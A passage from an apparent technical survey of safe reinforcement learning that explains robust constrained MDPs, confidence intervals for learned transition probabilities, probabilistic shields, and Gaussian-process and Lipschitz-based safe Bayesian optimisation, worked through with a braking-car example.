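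Dropping such ties can make the worst-case bound too pessimistic. Suppose a car makes ten stops, five on dry road and five on ice, and the designer does not know whether it has summer or winter tyres. With summer tyres, each stop fails with probability 0.01 on dry road and 0.03 on ice. With winter tyres, the probabilities are 0.03 on dry road and 0.01 on ice. The probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99⁵ × 0.97⁵, or 18 per cent, with either type of tyre. A rectangular set lets the adversary choose winter tyres for the dry stops and summer tyres for the icy ones, which raises the worst case to 26 per cent. A designer using this bound would reject the car under a 20 per cent limit, even though it meets the limit with either type of tyre.

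This error is on the safe side because the rectangular set contains the original one, so any policy that is safe under the whole rectangular set is also safe under the original. But there may be no policy that meets this requirement. Iyengar conceded that such an adversary is "not always appropriate".

Grand-Clément shows that the rectangular answer is exact for a different problem, in which the dynamics can change at every step and the adversary sees the current state first. The 26 per cent would be correct if somebody could swap the car's tyres between stops. In that problem, learning from experience doesn't help the controller. One of Grand-Clément's examples has two actions, one leading to a good state and the other to a bad one. The system then returns to the start. If each action always leads to the same state, a controller can try one at random and then stick with whichever is right,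 which gives an average of 999.5 good outcomes over 1,000 rounds. If the adversary can swap the actions before each round, the controller can't guarantee an average above 500.

### When reward and cost have different worst cases

In a robust constrained problem, the designer seeks the policy with the highest worst-case reward among those whose worst-case cost stays within budget. Each worst case is taken over the whole uncertainty set, and the dynamics that minimize a policy's reward may differ from those that maximize its cost.

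Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, construct an example with two states, which can be thought of as a car on the road and the same car in for a brake inspection. Each step on the road earns a reward of 1, and the constraint requires a minimum amount of inspection. Each step counts half as much as the one before. On the road, the controller can request an inspection, which the garage grants with a probability between 1/4 and 3/4. After an inspection, the car always returns to the road. The reward is lowest when the probability is 3/4, and the amount of inspection is lowest when it is 1/4.

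In an ordinary CMDP, a designer can replace the constraint with a weight λ on inspection. An algorithm finds the policy that maximizes reward plus λ times inspection, raises λ if there is too little inspection, and repeats. These primal-dual methods rely on strong duality, which means that for the right λ, the maximum of this sum, minus λ times the required amount of inspection, equals the highest reward achievable within the constraint.

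Strong duality fails for the car. If the controller requests an inspection with probability x at each step on the road, the worst-case reward is 16/(8 + 3x) and the worst-case amount of inspection is 2x/(8 + x). Suppose the constraint requires this amount to be at least 1/9. The best choice is then x = 8/17, with a reward of 1.700, but the dual problem has the value 1.727. As a function of the amount of inspection v, the reward is 3/(1 + v) − 1. This curve is convex, so for any multiplier, the reward plus the multiplier times v is largest at one end of the curve. The algorithm therefore never picks x = 8/17. It picks either x = 0, which breaks the constraint, or x = 1, which satisfies it but earns only 1.455.

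A fleet operator could get 1.727 by tossing a coin for each car to decide whether to request inspections always or never. The average amount of inspection would be sufficient, but half the cars would never be inspected. In an ordinary CMDP, a single policy without the initial coin toss can match the averages of any such mixture, which is why strong duality holds there. Ma and colleagues cite a proof that strong duality also holds in the robust case if a different class of policies is allowed. A duality gap removes the usual argument that primal-dual methods work but, as they also point out, does not prove that these methods fail.

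*Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) identifies another obstacle. Even with a fixed Lagrange multiplier on inspection, the robust recursion cannot handle the sum of reward and weighted inspection, because it uses one worst-case model for both, and their worst cases can differ. With a multiplier of 1, the car earns 1 per step wherever it is, so the sum is 2 under any single model. For x = 1, however, the separate worst cases add up to 1.68, so the recursion would overstate what the designer can count on.

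### Algorithms without prices

Both groups respond by working on the constraint directly. At every iteration, Ma and colleagues' algorithm computes the worst-case reward and the worst-case value of each constraint. If the policy violates a constraint by more than a set tolerance in the worst case, the algorithm adjusts the policy to improve that constraint's value. Otherwise it adjusts the policy to improve the reward, and it keeps the best policy found so far that meets the constraints within the tolerance.

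After T iterations, the expected loss of reward and the constraint violation are both at most of the order of 1/√T + c, where c is the largest total variation distance between two members of the uncertainty set at any state and action. More iterations shrink the first term but not c. In the inspection example, c is 0.5, which is more than the constraint requires. An earlier version of the proof left c out, and Ma and colleagues corrected it after discussion during review. The correction matters for safety because a designer who enlarges the set to be more confident that it contains the true dynamics also weakens the theorem's bound on constraint violation.

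Ganguly and colleagues get rid of this term. They write J₀ for the worst-case cost to be minimised, Jₙ for the worst-case cost in constraint n and bₙ for its budget, and minimise

max{ J₀/λ, the largest of Jₙ − bₙ }

When a policy exceeds a budget by a large amount, the second number is larger and the algorithm reduces the violation. Once the policy is within budget, the first number is larger and the algorithm reduces that instead. Costs lie between 0 and 1 per step, so J₀ is at most H = 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With λ = 2H/ε, the first number never exceeds ε/2. Any policy that meets the constraints therefore scores at most ε/2, so the policy with the lowest score cannot exceed a budget by more than ε/2.

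To remove the remaining violation, the designer must know a number ξ such that the optimal policy stays at least ξ below every budget in the worst case. The algorithm then tightens the budgets by ξ and finds a policy that meets all the original constraints and is within ε of the optimum in on the order of 1/(ξ²ε²) iterations. Without ξ, the number of iterations grows as 1/ε⁴ and the policy may exceed a budget by up to ε. For ε = 0.01 and ξ = 0.1, ignoring constants, the algorithm needs a million iterations with ξ and a hundred million without it. But ξ depends on how the optimal policy performs under the worst dynamics in the set, so the designer must know this about the dynamics as well.

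In Ganguly and colleagues' tests with a discount factor of 0.9, the method ran about two to four times as fast as an earlier one that uses binary search to find the best achievable cost. Both new algorithms need a subroutine that finds the worst case for any given policy, so in practice they also require rectangularity.

Varagapriya (2025), in *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models*, instead writes the whole problem as a single optimisation. The uncertainty sets are s-rectangular, and the probabilities deviate from observed values within intervals and ellipsoids. The problem is not convex, so the true optimum may be hard to find. Varagapriya considers only policies that apply the same rule at every step, and accepts that a better policy may exist outside this class.

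The guarantees from Ma, Ganguly and their colleagues cover only the final policy, as most CMDP guarantees do. Ma and colleagues tested their algorithm on a small grid with obstacles, training it in a simulator with no slipping. It still learned a detour that stays safe when the ground is slippery, while a non-robust version learned the shortest path.

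## Learning transition probabilities by counting

The worst-case calculations in the previous section start from a given uncertainty set. If a system has finitely many states and actions, a learner can build this set itself by trying every action in every state many times and counting how often each next state follows.

We can put the braking car in this form by dividing its distance from the obstacle and its speed into ten bands each. This gives 100 states, and the car has hit the obstacle in those with the lowest distance band. With four brake settings, there are 400 state-action pairs, each with 100 transition probabilities, one for every possible next state. The bands are an approximation, because a car at the fast end of a speed band needs more road to stop than one at the slow end. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking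 of Markov Decision Processes*, note that a designer can allow for such errors by enlarging the uncertainty set.

### An interval for one transition

Suppose the learner tries one action n times in one state and reaches a particular next state k times. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, turns these two numbers into a range for the true probability p. The designer first chooses an error probability τ. The upper end of the interval is the largest p at which k or fewer occurrences would still have a probability of τ/2. The lower end is the smallest p at which k or more would. In terms of the beta distribution's quantiles, the ends are

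lower = Beta⁻¹(τ/2; k, n − k + 1)

upper = Beta⁻¹(1 − τ/2; k + 1, n − k)

except that the lower end is 0 when k = 0 and the upper end is 1 when k = n. Whatever the true p is, the interval contains it with probability at least 1 − τ. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, point out that several popular alternatives, including the standard Wilson interval, reach the stated probability only on average over different values of p.

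For example, suppose the car fails to slow into the next speed band in 20 of 1,000 trials. With τ = 0.05, the interval for the probability of this failure runs from 1.2 to 3.1 per cent.

The calculation treats the trials as independent draws from one fixed distribution. If the brakes get hotter from trial to trial and the state does not include their temperature, p changes between trials, so there is no single value for the interval to contain.

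### Forty thousand intervals

A safety guarantee requires all the intervals to be correct. The car has 400 × 100 = 40,000 of them, and if each had a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, 2,000 could be wrong on average. The usual correction uses the union bound, under which the probability that at least one interval is wrong is at most the sum of their error probabilities. For 95 per cent confidence overall, each interval gets an error probability of τ = 0.05/40,000, or one in 800,000. The interval for 20 occurrences in 1,000 trials then widens to between 0.5 and 5.0 per cent.

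For a transition that never occurred, the upper end of the interval is 1 − (τ/2)^(1/n). After 1,000 trials this is 1.4 per cent, compared with 0.4 per cent for a single interval at τ = 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality, which many earlier methods used, would give 8.5 per cent, because its margin is the same for rare and common events. The difference matters for safety because the events of interest are usually rare.

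Even an uncertainty of 1.4 percentage points can be too much. Suppose all 1,000 trials of an action led to the same harmless state. The lower end of the interval for that state's probability is 98.6 per cent, so the adversary in the robust Bellman recursion can assign the remaining 1.4 per cent to a collision. Over 50 such steps, the car's worst-case probability of a collision is 51 per cent, even though none of the trials ended in one.

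Doubling the number of trials roughly halves the 1.4 per cent bound. Reducing the number of intervals helps much less, because the bound grows only with the logarithm of that number. If each action had just three possible next states and the designer knew which, there would be 1,200 intervals instead of 40,000, but the bound would fall only to 1.1 per cent. That knowledge helps mainly because the designer can set the other 97 probabilities for each action to exactly zero.

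### Transitions nobody has seen

Counting alone can never justify that zero, because the upper end 1 − (τ/2)^(1/n) is positive for every n. Reducing it to one in a million would take about 14 million trials of every action in every state.

A small positive bound may be enough for a short task, but not for a guarantee that lasts forever. Kueffner and colleagues illustrate this with a coin tossed repeatedly. The probability of eventually getting heads is 1 if heads has any chance at all, and 0 otherwise. Any finite run of tails is consistent with both cases. Likewise, a car with any fixed positive chance of crashing at each step will eventually crash if it drives forever.

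Researchers handle this by making one of two assumptions. In the grey-box setting, the designer knows which transitions are possible (the graph of the system) but not their probabilities. In the black-box setting, the designer doesn't know the graph but knows a lower bound, p_min, on the probability of every possible transition. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (2015) showed that for systems without a choice of actions, knowing p_min is enough to give confidence bounds on the probability of events with no time limit.

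Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) show in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* that if an action can lead out of some set of states, the probability of missing this in n trials is at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. Suppose the designer assumes that p_min is 1 per cent and wants to know which of the car's 400 state-action pairs can lead directly to a collision. After 895 trials of each pair, the probability of missing any pair that can is at most 5 per cent. If p_min is 0.1 per cent, the same guarantee requires 8,983 trials of each pair.

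If the assumption is wrong, the conclusion is wrong too. Suppose an action causes a collision once in 10,000 trials on average. There is a 91 per cent chance that 895 trials include no collision, in which case the designer would record the collision as impossible. A designer who assumes the graph without running trials makes the same mistake if they forget about brake failure.

Learning the entire graph takes more data. One test adds up the lower ends of the intervals for all the next states seen so far. If the sum exceeds 1 − p_min, no other transition is possible, because it would need a probability of at least p_min. With the car's 40,000 intervals and p_min = 1 per cent, an action that always leads to the same state passes after 1,422 trials. An action with two equally likely outcomes needs about 235,000 trials, because the intervals for probabilities near one half are much wider.

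Ashok and colleagues measured how much knowing the graph helps. They ran their algorithm for 30 minutes on each of 16 benchmark problems to estimate the probability of reaching a goal. When the algorithm was given the number of possible next states for each action, its final interval for that probability was less than 0.1 wide on all 16 problems. When it was given only p_min, the interval was that narrow on six problems, and the algorithm learned nothing on five.

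In this literature, an "unknown" MDP can still have a known set of possible transitions. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "unknown MDP" for a model that lists the possible next states for every action but not their probabilities. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise gives nonexistent transitions a probability of exactly zero.

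### A shield built from counts

A shield stops a learner from taking actions that would break a safety requirement. Earlier shields that allow a limited probability of failure needed the true transition probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds such a shield from Clopper-Pearson intervals instead.

The designer states a requirement, such as never hitting the obstacle, and the highest acceptable probability p of violating it, which becomes the initial violation budget. The robust Bellman recursion gives an upper bound on the probability of a violation from each state. At each step, the learner proposes an action, or a random choice between actions, and assigns every possible next state a new budget no lower than that state's bound. The shield permits the proposal only if the expected new budget, under the worst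 transition probabilities in the set, does not exceed the current budget.

Suppose the car has a budget of 5 per cent. If it brakes now, the bound on a later collision is 1 per cent. If it keeps its speed, it will reach either ice, where the bound is 20 per cent, or dry road, where it is 1 per cent. If the data give a range of 10 to 20 per cent for the probability of ice, the worst-case expected budget is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 1 = 4.8 per cent, so the car may keep its speed. With fewer data, the range might extend to 25 per cent, which would raise the expected budget to 5.75 per cent. The shield would then block this action on its own, but would still let the learner choose it with a probability of up to 0.84 and brake otherwise, since the average over the two actions stays within 5 per cent.

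A state in which the requirement has already failed has a budget of 1. Since the expected budget never rises, the probability of reaching such a state is at most the initial p. This is the core of the soundness theorem: if the true transition probabilities lie in the learned set, every policy that obeys the shield breaks the requirement with probability at most p. The theorem covers the policies the learner tries during training as well as the final one. It also requires the computed bound at the starting state to be at most p, so no shield can be built if the intervals are too wide. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove, under further conditions, that the best reward available under the shield approaches the best safe reward as the intervals shrink.

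They compared four shields. One used the true probabilities, and another treated the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. The other two used intervals with 95 per cent overall confidence, one with a known graph and the other with only p_min. They tested the shields in three environments, each in two versions. In media streaming, the learner tries to keep a data buffer from running empty. In a grid world, it moves between coloured goals on a 15 × 15 board and sometimes slips. In Pacman, it collects coins while a ghost chases it.

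| Task | Safety requirement | Required probability | States in the shield's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | Use the fast setting at most 50 times | 50% | 1,040 |
| Media streaming, second version | Keep a randomly changing danger level at 20 or below | 50% | 2,222 |
| Grid world | Never enter a bomb cell | 50% | 225 |
| Grid world, second version | After a bomb, reach a medic cell within ten steps and stay for one more | 99% | 4,950 |
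| Pacman | Never meet the ghost | 95% | 4,624 |
| Slippery Pacman | Never meet the ghost | 50% | 4,624 |

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair. With small and moderate sample sizes, the shield based on observed frequencies often missed the required probability, although it frequently earned high rewards. Both interval shields met the requirement wherever they could be built, but in slippery Pacman the smallest sample sizes left the intervals too wide to build either. With more data, the interval shields' rewards came close to those of the shield that used the true probabilities.

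The measured safety rates are weak evidence that the stricter requirements are met, because each evaluation used only 15 episodes. Even if all 15 are safe, the 95 per cent Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of a safe episode has a lower bound of 78 per cent. A Pacman policy that met the ghost in 10 per cent of episodes, twice the permitted rate, would have a 21 per cent chance of completing all 15 with no violations. The averages cover three training runs, but even 45 safe episodes out of 45 would raise the lower bound to only 92 per cent. Confirming 99 per cent would take 368 episodes with no violations. For the four tasks that require 50 per cent, 15 episodes can be enough. For the other two, the evidence that the interval shields are safe enough comes mainly from the theorem.

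The method also needs a simulator that can start in any state and try any action, including dangerous ones. The grid world has 225 states and five actions, so taking 20,000 samples of each state-action pair would require 22.5 million samples. For the car, 1,000 trials of each pair would total 400,000, and in many of them the car would start too fast and too close to the obstacle to stop. The guarantee of safety during training applies only after this sampling, just as Eisele and colleagues counted failures only after collecting their initial data.

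### Adding data until the intervals are narrow enough

Collecting more samples because the intervals are too wide to build a shield can invalidate the stated confidence. A Clopper-Pearson interval is reliable when the number of trials is fixed in advance, but a designer who keeps sampling until the result looks good enough has several chances to get a misleading interval. Kueffner and colleagues prove that if a learner keeps recomputing a standard interval with the same small error probability, then for some values of p the interval will almost surely exclude the true value at some point.

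They find this error in the correctness proofs of several published methods, but could not make the programs fail reliably because the programs use Hoeffding's very wide intervals. One repair is to divide the error probability among the checks, with half for the first, a quarter for the second, and so on. For the car's unseen transitions, this raises the bound at the first check, after 1,000 trials, from 1.42 to 1.49 per cent. Kueffner and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at all sample sizes simultaneously with the stated probability. In their tests, this needed on average a fiftieth as many samples as Ashok and colleagues' method.

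*Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) presents a learner that can stop at any moment and return a robust policy. It assumes a known graph and offers two kinds of interval. The first uses Hoeffding's inequality. The second averages the real data with a prior range, which counts as a small number of imaginary trials. If new data fall outside the current range, this interval can widen again, so it can also follow probabilities that change. In the paper's experiments, the second kind led to an optimal policy sooner than the alternatives, and the resulting performance estimates were usually cautious. But Meggendorfer and colleagues criticise the method because these intervals have no coverage guarantee. With the paper's prior, 10,000 trials processed together give an interval only 0.1 percentage points wide. If the true probability of a skid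 is 2 per cent, the observed frequency typically misses it by 0.14 points, and the upper end of the interval falls below the true value about a quarter of the time.

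## Learning continuous dynamics with confidence bounds

Counting works when a system has finitely many states and the learner can visit each many times. A real car's distance and speed vary continuously, so it almost never returns to exactly the same state. The learner therefore has to infer what happens in one state from measurements in others, and researchers often use a Gaussian process for this.

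### From measurements to a band

Suppose a delivery car approaches an obstacle at 20 m/s and always brakes fully from 40 metres away. It stops in time if it decelerates at 5 m/s² or more. The deceleration depends on the load x, in kilograms, but the learner doesn't know how. The nominal model gives a deceleration of 7 m/s² for every load.

The designer first chooses a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that describes how closely the outputs at two inputs are related. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)), which is 1 for equal loads and falls towards 0 as the difference between them grows. The length scale ℓ, here 200 kg, sets how quickly it falls.

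After some tests, let y be the list of measured deviations from 7, K the matrix of kernel values between the tested loads, kₓ the list of kernel values between x and the tested loads, and λ the assumed variance of the measurement noise. The prediction and the uncertainty are then

μ(x) = 7 + kₓᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹kₓ

Suppose one test with a 100 kg load gives 7.6 m/s², with an error of at most 0.2, and λ is 0.2² = 0.04. For a 200 kg load, the kernel value is 0.882, so the prediction is 7 + 0.882 × 0.6/1.04 = 7.51 and the uncertainty is √(1 − 0.882²/1.04) = 0.50. At 100 kg the uncertainty is only 0.20, and at 700 kg it is almost 1, its value before any test.

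The band runs from μ − βσ to μ + βσ, where β is a multiplier the designer must set. A safe learner treats the lower end as the worst case, so it permits a load only if the lower end is at least 5. When the unknown function is the dynamics, the learner usually fits one Gaussian process to each coordinate of the next state, and the bands together form the uncertainty set. Coverage then means the true function lies inside the band at every input.

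With a fixed kernel, σ depends on where the tests took place but not on the measured values, so a surprising result changes the prediction without widening the confidence band.

### The number that the data do not supply

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* reviews several valid formulas for β. For λ below 1, as here, one of them is

β = B + (R/√λ) × √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ))

R describes the size of the noise. If no error exceeds 0.2, R = 0.2 is enough. B is an upper bound on the RKHS norm of the unknown function, which here is the deviation from 7. Everything else in the formula comes from the tested inputs or the designer's choices. If B, R and the kernel are right, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the function lies inside the band at all inputs and after every test.

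The reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) is the set of functions that are sums of scaled copies of the kernel, plus the limits of such sums. If a function is a sum of bumps αᵢk(·, xᵢ), its squared norm is the sum of αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs of bumps. A single bump of height 3 has a norm of 3.

Suppose the car's deceleration is close to 7.6 at 100 kg but falls to 4 at 700 kg. We can describe this with a bump of height 0.6 at 100 kg and a dip of depth 3 at 700 kg, which give a norm of 3.05, compared with 0.6 without the dip. The dip changes the deceleration at 100 kg by only 0.03, far less than the measurement error, so the test cannot distinguish the function with the dip from the one without it. Data can show that the norm is at least a certain size, but they cannot rule out a larger norm caused by a dip where nobody has measured.

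The table gives the lower end of the band after the single test, for δ = 0.01. The first column uses β = 2, a common shortcut, instead of the value from the formula.

| Load | β = 2 | B = 3.5 (β = 7.0) | B = 10 (β = 13.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kg | 7.2 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| 150 kg | 6.9 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| 200 kg | 6.5 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| 700 kg | 5.01 | below 0 | below 0 |

With β = 2, the learner approves all four loads. At 700 kg the car needs 50 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 8.9 m/s. With B = 3.5, which is valid, the learner approves 150 kg but not 200. If a test at 150 kg gives 7.5, the lower end at 200 kg rises to 5.2 and the learner can test that load. Staying at 100 kg for 25 tests would have reduced the uncertainty at 200 kg only from 0.50 to 0.47.

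The choice of kernel is also an assumption. The unknown function must belong to the kernel's RKHS, and a wrong length scale can be enough to exclude it.

### A safe region that grows

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) contains an early theorem about safe learning with confidence bounds. It splits the dynamics into a known part, such as a model from physics, and an unknown error that a Gaussian process learns. A policy counts as safe in a state if it brings the system from that state back to a target, such as a pendulum's upright position. These states form the policy's region of attraction.

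To find such states, they use a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, like height in a bowl. If every step lowers v throughout the region where v ≤ c, a system that starts in this region stays there and converges to the target. For a car whose only state is its speed and whose target is standstill, v could be the squared speed. Braking from 20 m/s at 5 m/s² for 0.1 seconds lowers v from 400 to about 380.

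The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Convert the band for the next state into an upper bound on the next value of v.
2. Check on a grid of states that this bound is below the current value of v by a margin. The margin covers the states between grid points.
3. Choose the policy and the value of c that make the certified region as large as possible.
4. Within the region, find the state and action with the widest band from which the next state is still certain to lie in the region, and take a measurement there. The current policy serves as the backup.
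5. Update the Gaussian process.

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the certified region always lies inside the true region of attraction and no measurement takes the system out of it. They also prove that the certified region grows and that, after finitely many measurements, the algorithm has explored at least as much as a comparison method that knows the next value of v to within a chosen error at every state and action it has certified.

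| Assumption | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The dynamics are deterministic and their Lipschitz constants are known | The margin between grid points |
| The policy has a known Lipschitz constant | The same margin, since the policy affects the next state |
| The unknown error has an RKHS norm of at most B | The value of β |
| The state is fully observable and the size of the measurement noise is known | The value of β |
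| Somebody supplies a Lyapunov function | The test of whether a state is safe |
| An initial policy is safe in some small region | The first measurements |
| The learner can reach any state in the certified region | Growth of the region, but not safety |

The safety proof works with any calibrated model, meaning one whose confidence bands contain the true dynamics with the stated probability. Berkenkamp and colleagues use the norm bound to show that a Gaussian process is calibrated.

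They tested a practical version on a simulated pendulum, starting from a model with too little mass and no friction. The certified region grew over 50 measurements and the pendulum never fell. However, they fixed β at 2 because the theoretical band was so wide. They note that the condition then holds with high probability at each state separately, but not at all states jointly. The experiment shows that the method can work, but it doesn't test the theorem's band.

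### SafeOpt with valid and invalid bands

A simpler algorithm has made it possible to measure what the shortcut costs. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, looks for the best setting of a system, such as the gains of a controller, without trying any setting whose performance falls below a threshold h. Its Gaussian process models performance as a function of the setting, so it doesn't need a model of the dynamics themselves. It starts with some settings known to be safe. At each step it does the following:

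1. It computes the band from all the measurements so far.
2. It adds new settings to the safe set, using the lower end of the band and a Lipschitz constant L in the same way as the earlier car that raised its approach speed step by step.
3. Within the safe set, it picks out the settings that might be the best and those where a good result might make the safe set larger.
4. It tries whichever of these has the widest band.

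The safety argument depends entirely on steps 1 and 2, so the guarantee holds only if β is valid. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) report in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that all earlier implementations they know of replaced the valid formula with a heuristic, usually β = 2.

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* measures how often the true function leaves the confidence band when β = 2. The experiment used 100 random functions with an RKHS norm of exactly 10 and, for each one, 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements. On average, the function left the band somewhere in 27 per cent of cases, but the rate varied widely between functions, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points.

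They then ran SafeOpt, and on one function with a true norm of 10, the version with β = 2 broke the safety constraint in 2,862 of 10,000 runs. With a valid formula for β, the true norm and δ = 0.01, no runs broke it. When they kept the formula but set the norm to 2.5, a quarter of its true value, 1,338 runs broke the constraint, while a valid guarantee at δ = 0.01 would allow about 100.

These two failure counts are the worst among the 100 functions. The averages are much lower:

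| | β = 2 | Norm set to 2.5 | Norm set to 10 (true) | Norm set to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs, average | 3.95% | 0.86% | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe runs, worst function | 28.6% | 13.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Runs that never started | 1.9% | 3.2% | 30.4% | 68.3% |
| Final performance | 88.8% | 88.8% | 82.5% | 76.7% |

Final performance is how far the best setting found lies above the threshold, as a percentage of the highest possible value. The theorem limits the failure rate to 1 per cent for each function separately. With the norm set to 2.5, the average failure rate is below 1 per cent, but the rate for the worst function is 13 times the limit. An engineer whose one machine resembles that function would face the higher rate.

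### Why a very high norm is no escape

Choosing a very high norm avoids the danger of one that is too low, but it can prevent learning from starting. In the experiment, doubling the norm from its true value of 10 to 20 raised the share of runs that never started from 30 to 68 per cent. In the braking example, B = 10 makes the band so wide that the method cannot certify even the 100 kg load that the car has just tested safely.

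Safety guarantees can also require a lot of computation. Vignola and colleagues enforce safety on a finite set of sampled dynamics, and need enough samples for at least one to be close to the true dynamics. The required number grows roughly as exp(dB²/2), where d is the number of state coordinates. For a car with two coordinates and δ = 0.01, their formula requires at least 11 samples if B = 1, about 37,000 if B = 3, and more than 300 billion if B = 5. They report that far fewer are enough in practice, but their theorem does not cover those smaller numbers.

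A more basic problem is that nobody knows what counts as a high value for B, the bound on the norm. The 2024 study reviews the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and finds none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into a number. For many kernels, for instance, the norm is a kind of energy that penalises rapid oscillation, but calculating it requires the function that the learner doesn't know. Even a function that an engineer would call simple can have no valid bound. Suppose the car's deceleration stays constant up to 400 kg and then falls in a straight line. This function has a kink, and no function with a kink belongs to the RKHS of the squared exponential kernel, so no finite B is valid.

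A designer also cannot tune β or B by trial and error, because that would allow the failures that the guarantee was meant to prevent.

### Replacing the norm with a limit on slope

The same study proposes LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, which takes the Gaussian process out of the safety check. If a measurement at x gives y, the algorithm adds x′ to the safe set when

y − E − L × |x − x′| ≥ h

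E is the largest possible measurement error and L is the largest possible slope. This is SafeOpt's rule with y − E in place of the lower end of the band. If E and L are right, every setting it adds is safe with certainty, not just with high probability. The Gaussian process now only determines which safe setting to try next, so a poor value of β can slow the search but not make it unsafe.

For the delivery car, if each extra kilogram reduces the deceleration by at most 0.01 m/s², the test at 100 kg lets the learner approve another (7.6 − 0.2 − 5)/0.01 = 240 kg. If the learner wrongly assumed a limit of 0.003 m/s², it would approve another 800 kg, which would include the 700 kg load that causes the crash.

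LoSBO had no unsafe runs in the experiment, and its final performance of 90.9 per cent was better than that of SafeOpt with the true norm. But the researchers calculated L from the true function and added 10 per cent, which real designers cannot do. Fiedler and colleagues suggest that in practice L could come from physical knowledge or a high-fidelity simulation. Estimating it from measurements is circular, since the measurements themselves have to be safe. Even so, engineers can discuss a maximum slope and check it against experience much more easily than an RKHS norm. Unlike SafeOpt, LoSBO has no proof that it will find the best reachable setting.

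### Estimating the norm from data

Another reply is to keep the norm but try to estimate it. In *PACSBO*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) start with the norm of the fitted function μ, which tends to be too low. They train a neural network to predict the true norm from this value and from how densely the learner has sampled. Then they generate many random functions that fit the measurements, average their norms, add a statistical margin, and check that the network's estimate is at least as large as the result. If the estimate is still too small after a maximum number of random functions, the algorithm multiplies it by a safety factor set by the user.

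Their theorem assumes that the true norm is no larger than the average norm of all such random functions. They acknowledge that this assumption can fail, especially when the true norm is very large and there are few measurements. They left a proof of safety for the whole algorithm to later work.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) provides that proof. Its algorithm sorts the random functions by norm and discards only as many of those with the highest norms as a statistical theorem allows. The bound no longer depends on the neural network being accurate. With the settings used in the paper's experiments, the algorithm is safe throughout with probability at least 0.9 × 0.99, or 89 per cent, and this guarantee holds with 99 per cent confidence.

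The new theorem assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions. The 2025 paper acknowledges that this amounts to having an oracle that can sample from nature's distribution, and that the approach is essentially Bayesian. In the braking example, dips like the one at 700 kg have to appear in the random functions about as often as they occur in real cars. If the random functions hardly ever include such dips, the estimate will be too low, and tests at 100 kg will not reveal the error.

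The estimate was too low for only two of 200 artificial functions. But the researchers built those functions from random bumps, much as the algorithm builds its own, so the functions nearly satisfied the assumption by design. The comparison with SafeOpt better shows the effect of fixing the norm in advance. On a function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt failed when the norm was set to 1 and did not find the optimum in the available time when it was set to 25. The new algorithm found the optimum without a failure. It also tuned a controller for a real pendulum over 30 trials, all safe.

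### Neural network ensembles

Gaussian processes become slow with large data sets, and faster approximations can underestimate the uncertainty. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that one popular approximation usually does. For complex robots, researchers often instead train an ensemble, a group of neural networks that learn the same task from different random starting points, and use the networks' disagreement as σ.

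Vignola and colleagues tested this on a remote-controlled race car that acts 60 times a second and must drive around an obstacle. They trained the ensemble on recorded drives, then let the car keep learning while requiring every network to predict acceptable costs. The car improved on its initial policy and remained safe in three repetitions. A version that used only the networks' average prediction had higher collision costs. Their safety theorem covers only Gaussian processes, so it doesn't apply to the ensemble.

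Disagreement between networks suggests uncertainty, but their agreement is only weak evidence of accuracy because they can all make the same error. If every drive in the training data had a load below 200 kg, all the networks might extend the same gentle trend to 700 kg and miss the dip. A Gaussian process with this kernel at least returns to its initial uncertainty far from the data, which an ensemble is not guaranteed to do.

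### Conformal calibration of learned models

Conformal prediction can turn the output of any model into an interval with a proven error rate, without a kernel or a norm. Suppose an engineer records 99 stops that the model did not see in training and sorts the model's errors in predicting deceleration by size. If the 95th smallest error is, say, 0.8 m/s², her interval for each new stop is the prediction plus or minus 0.8 m/s². If the next stop is exchangeable with the 99, meaning that all orderings of the 100 stops are equally likely, the interval contains the true deceleration with probability at least 95 per cent.

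The proof relies on exchangeability. If the 99 recorded stops had loads below 200 kg and the next has 700 kg, the engineer can conclude nothing from the 0.8. Zhou and colleagues note that a robot easily breaks this condition if it keeps collecting data and updating its model. They use adaptive conformal prediction, which widens the interval after each miss and narrows it slightly after each success. With a 5 per cent target, the adjustment after a miss is 19 times as large as the one after a success, so the two balance when one prediction in twenty misses. This can control the long-run error rate, but the interval widens only after a miss, and a car that makes ten predictions a second would still miss once every two seconds on average.

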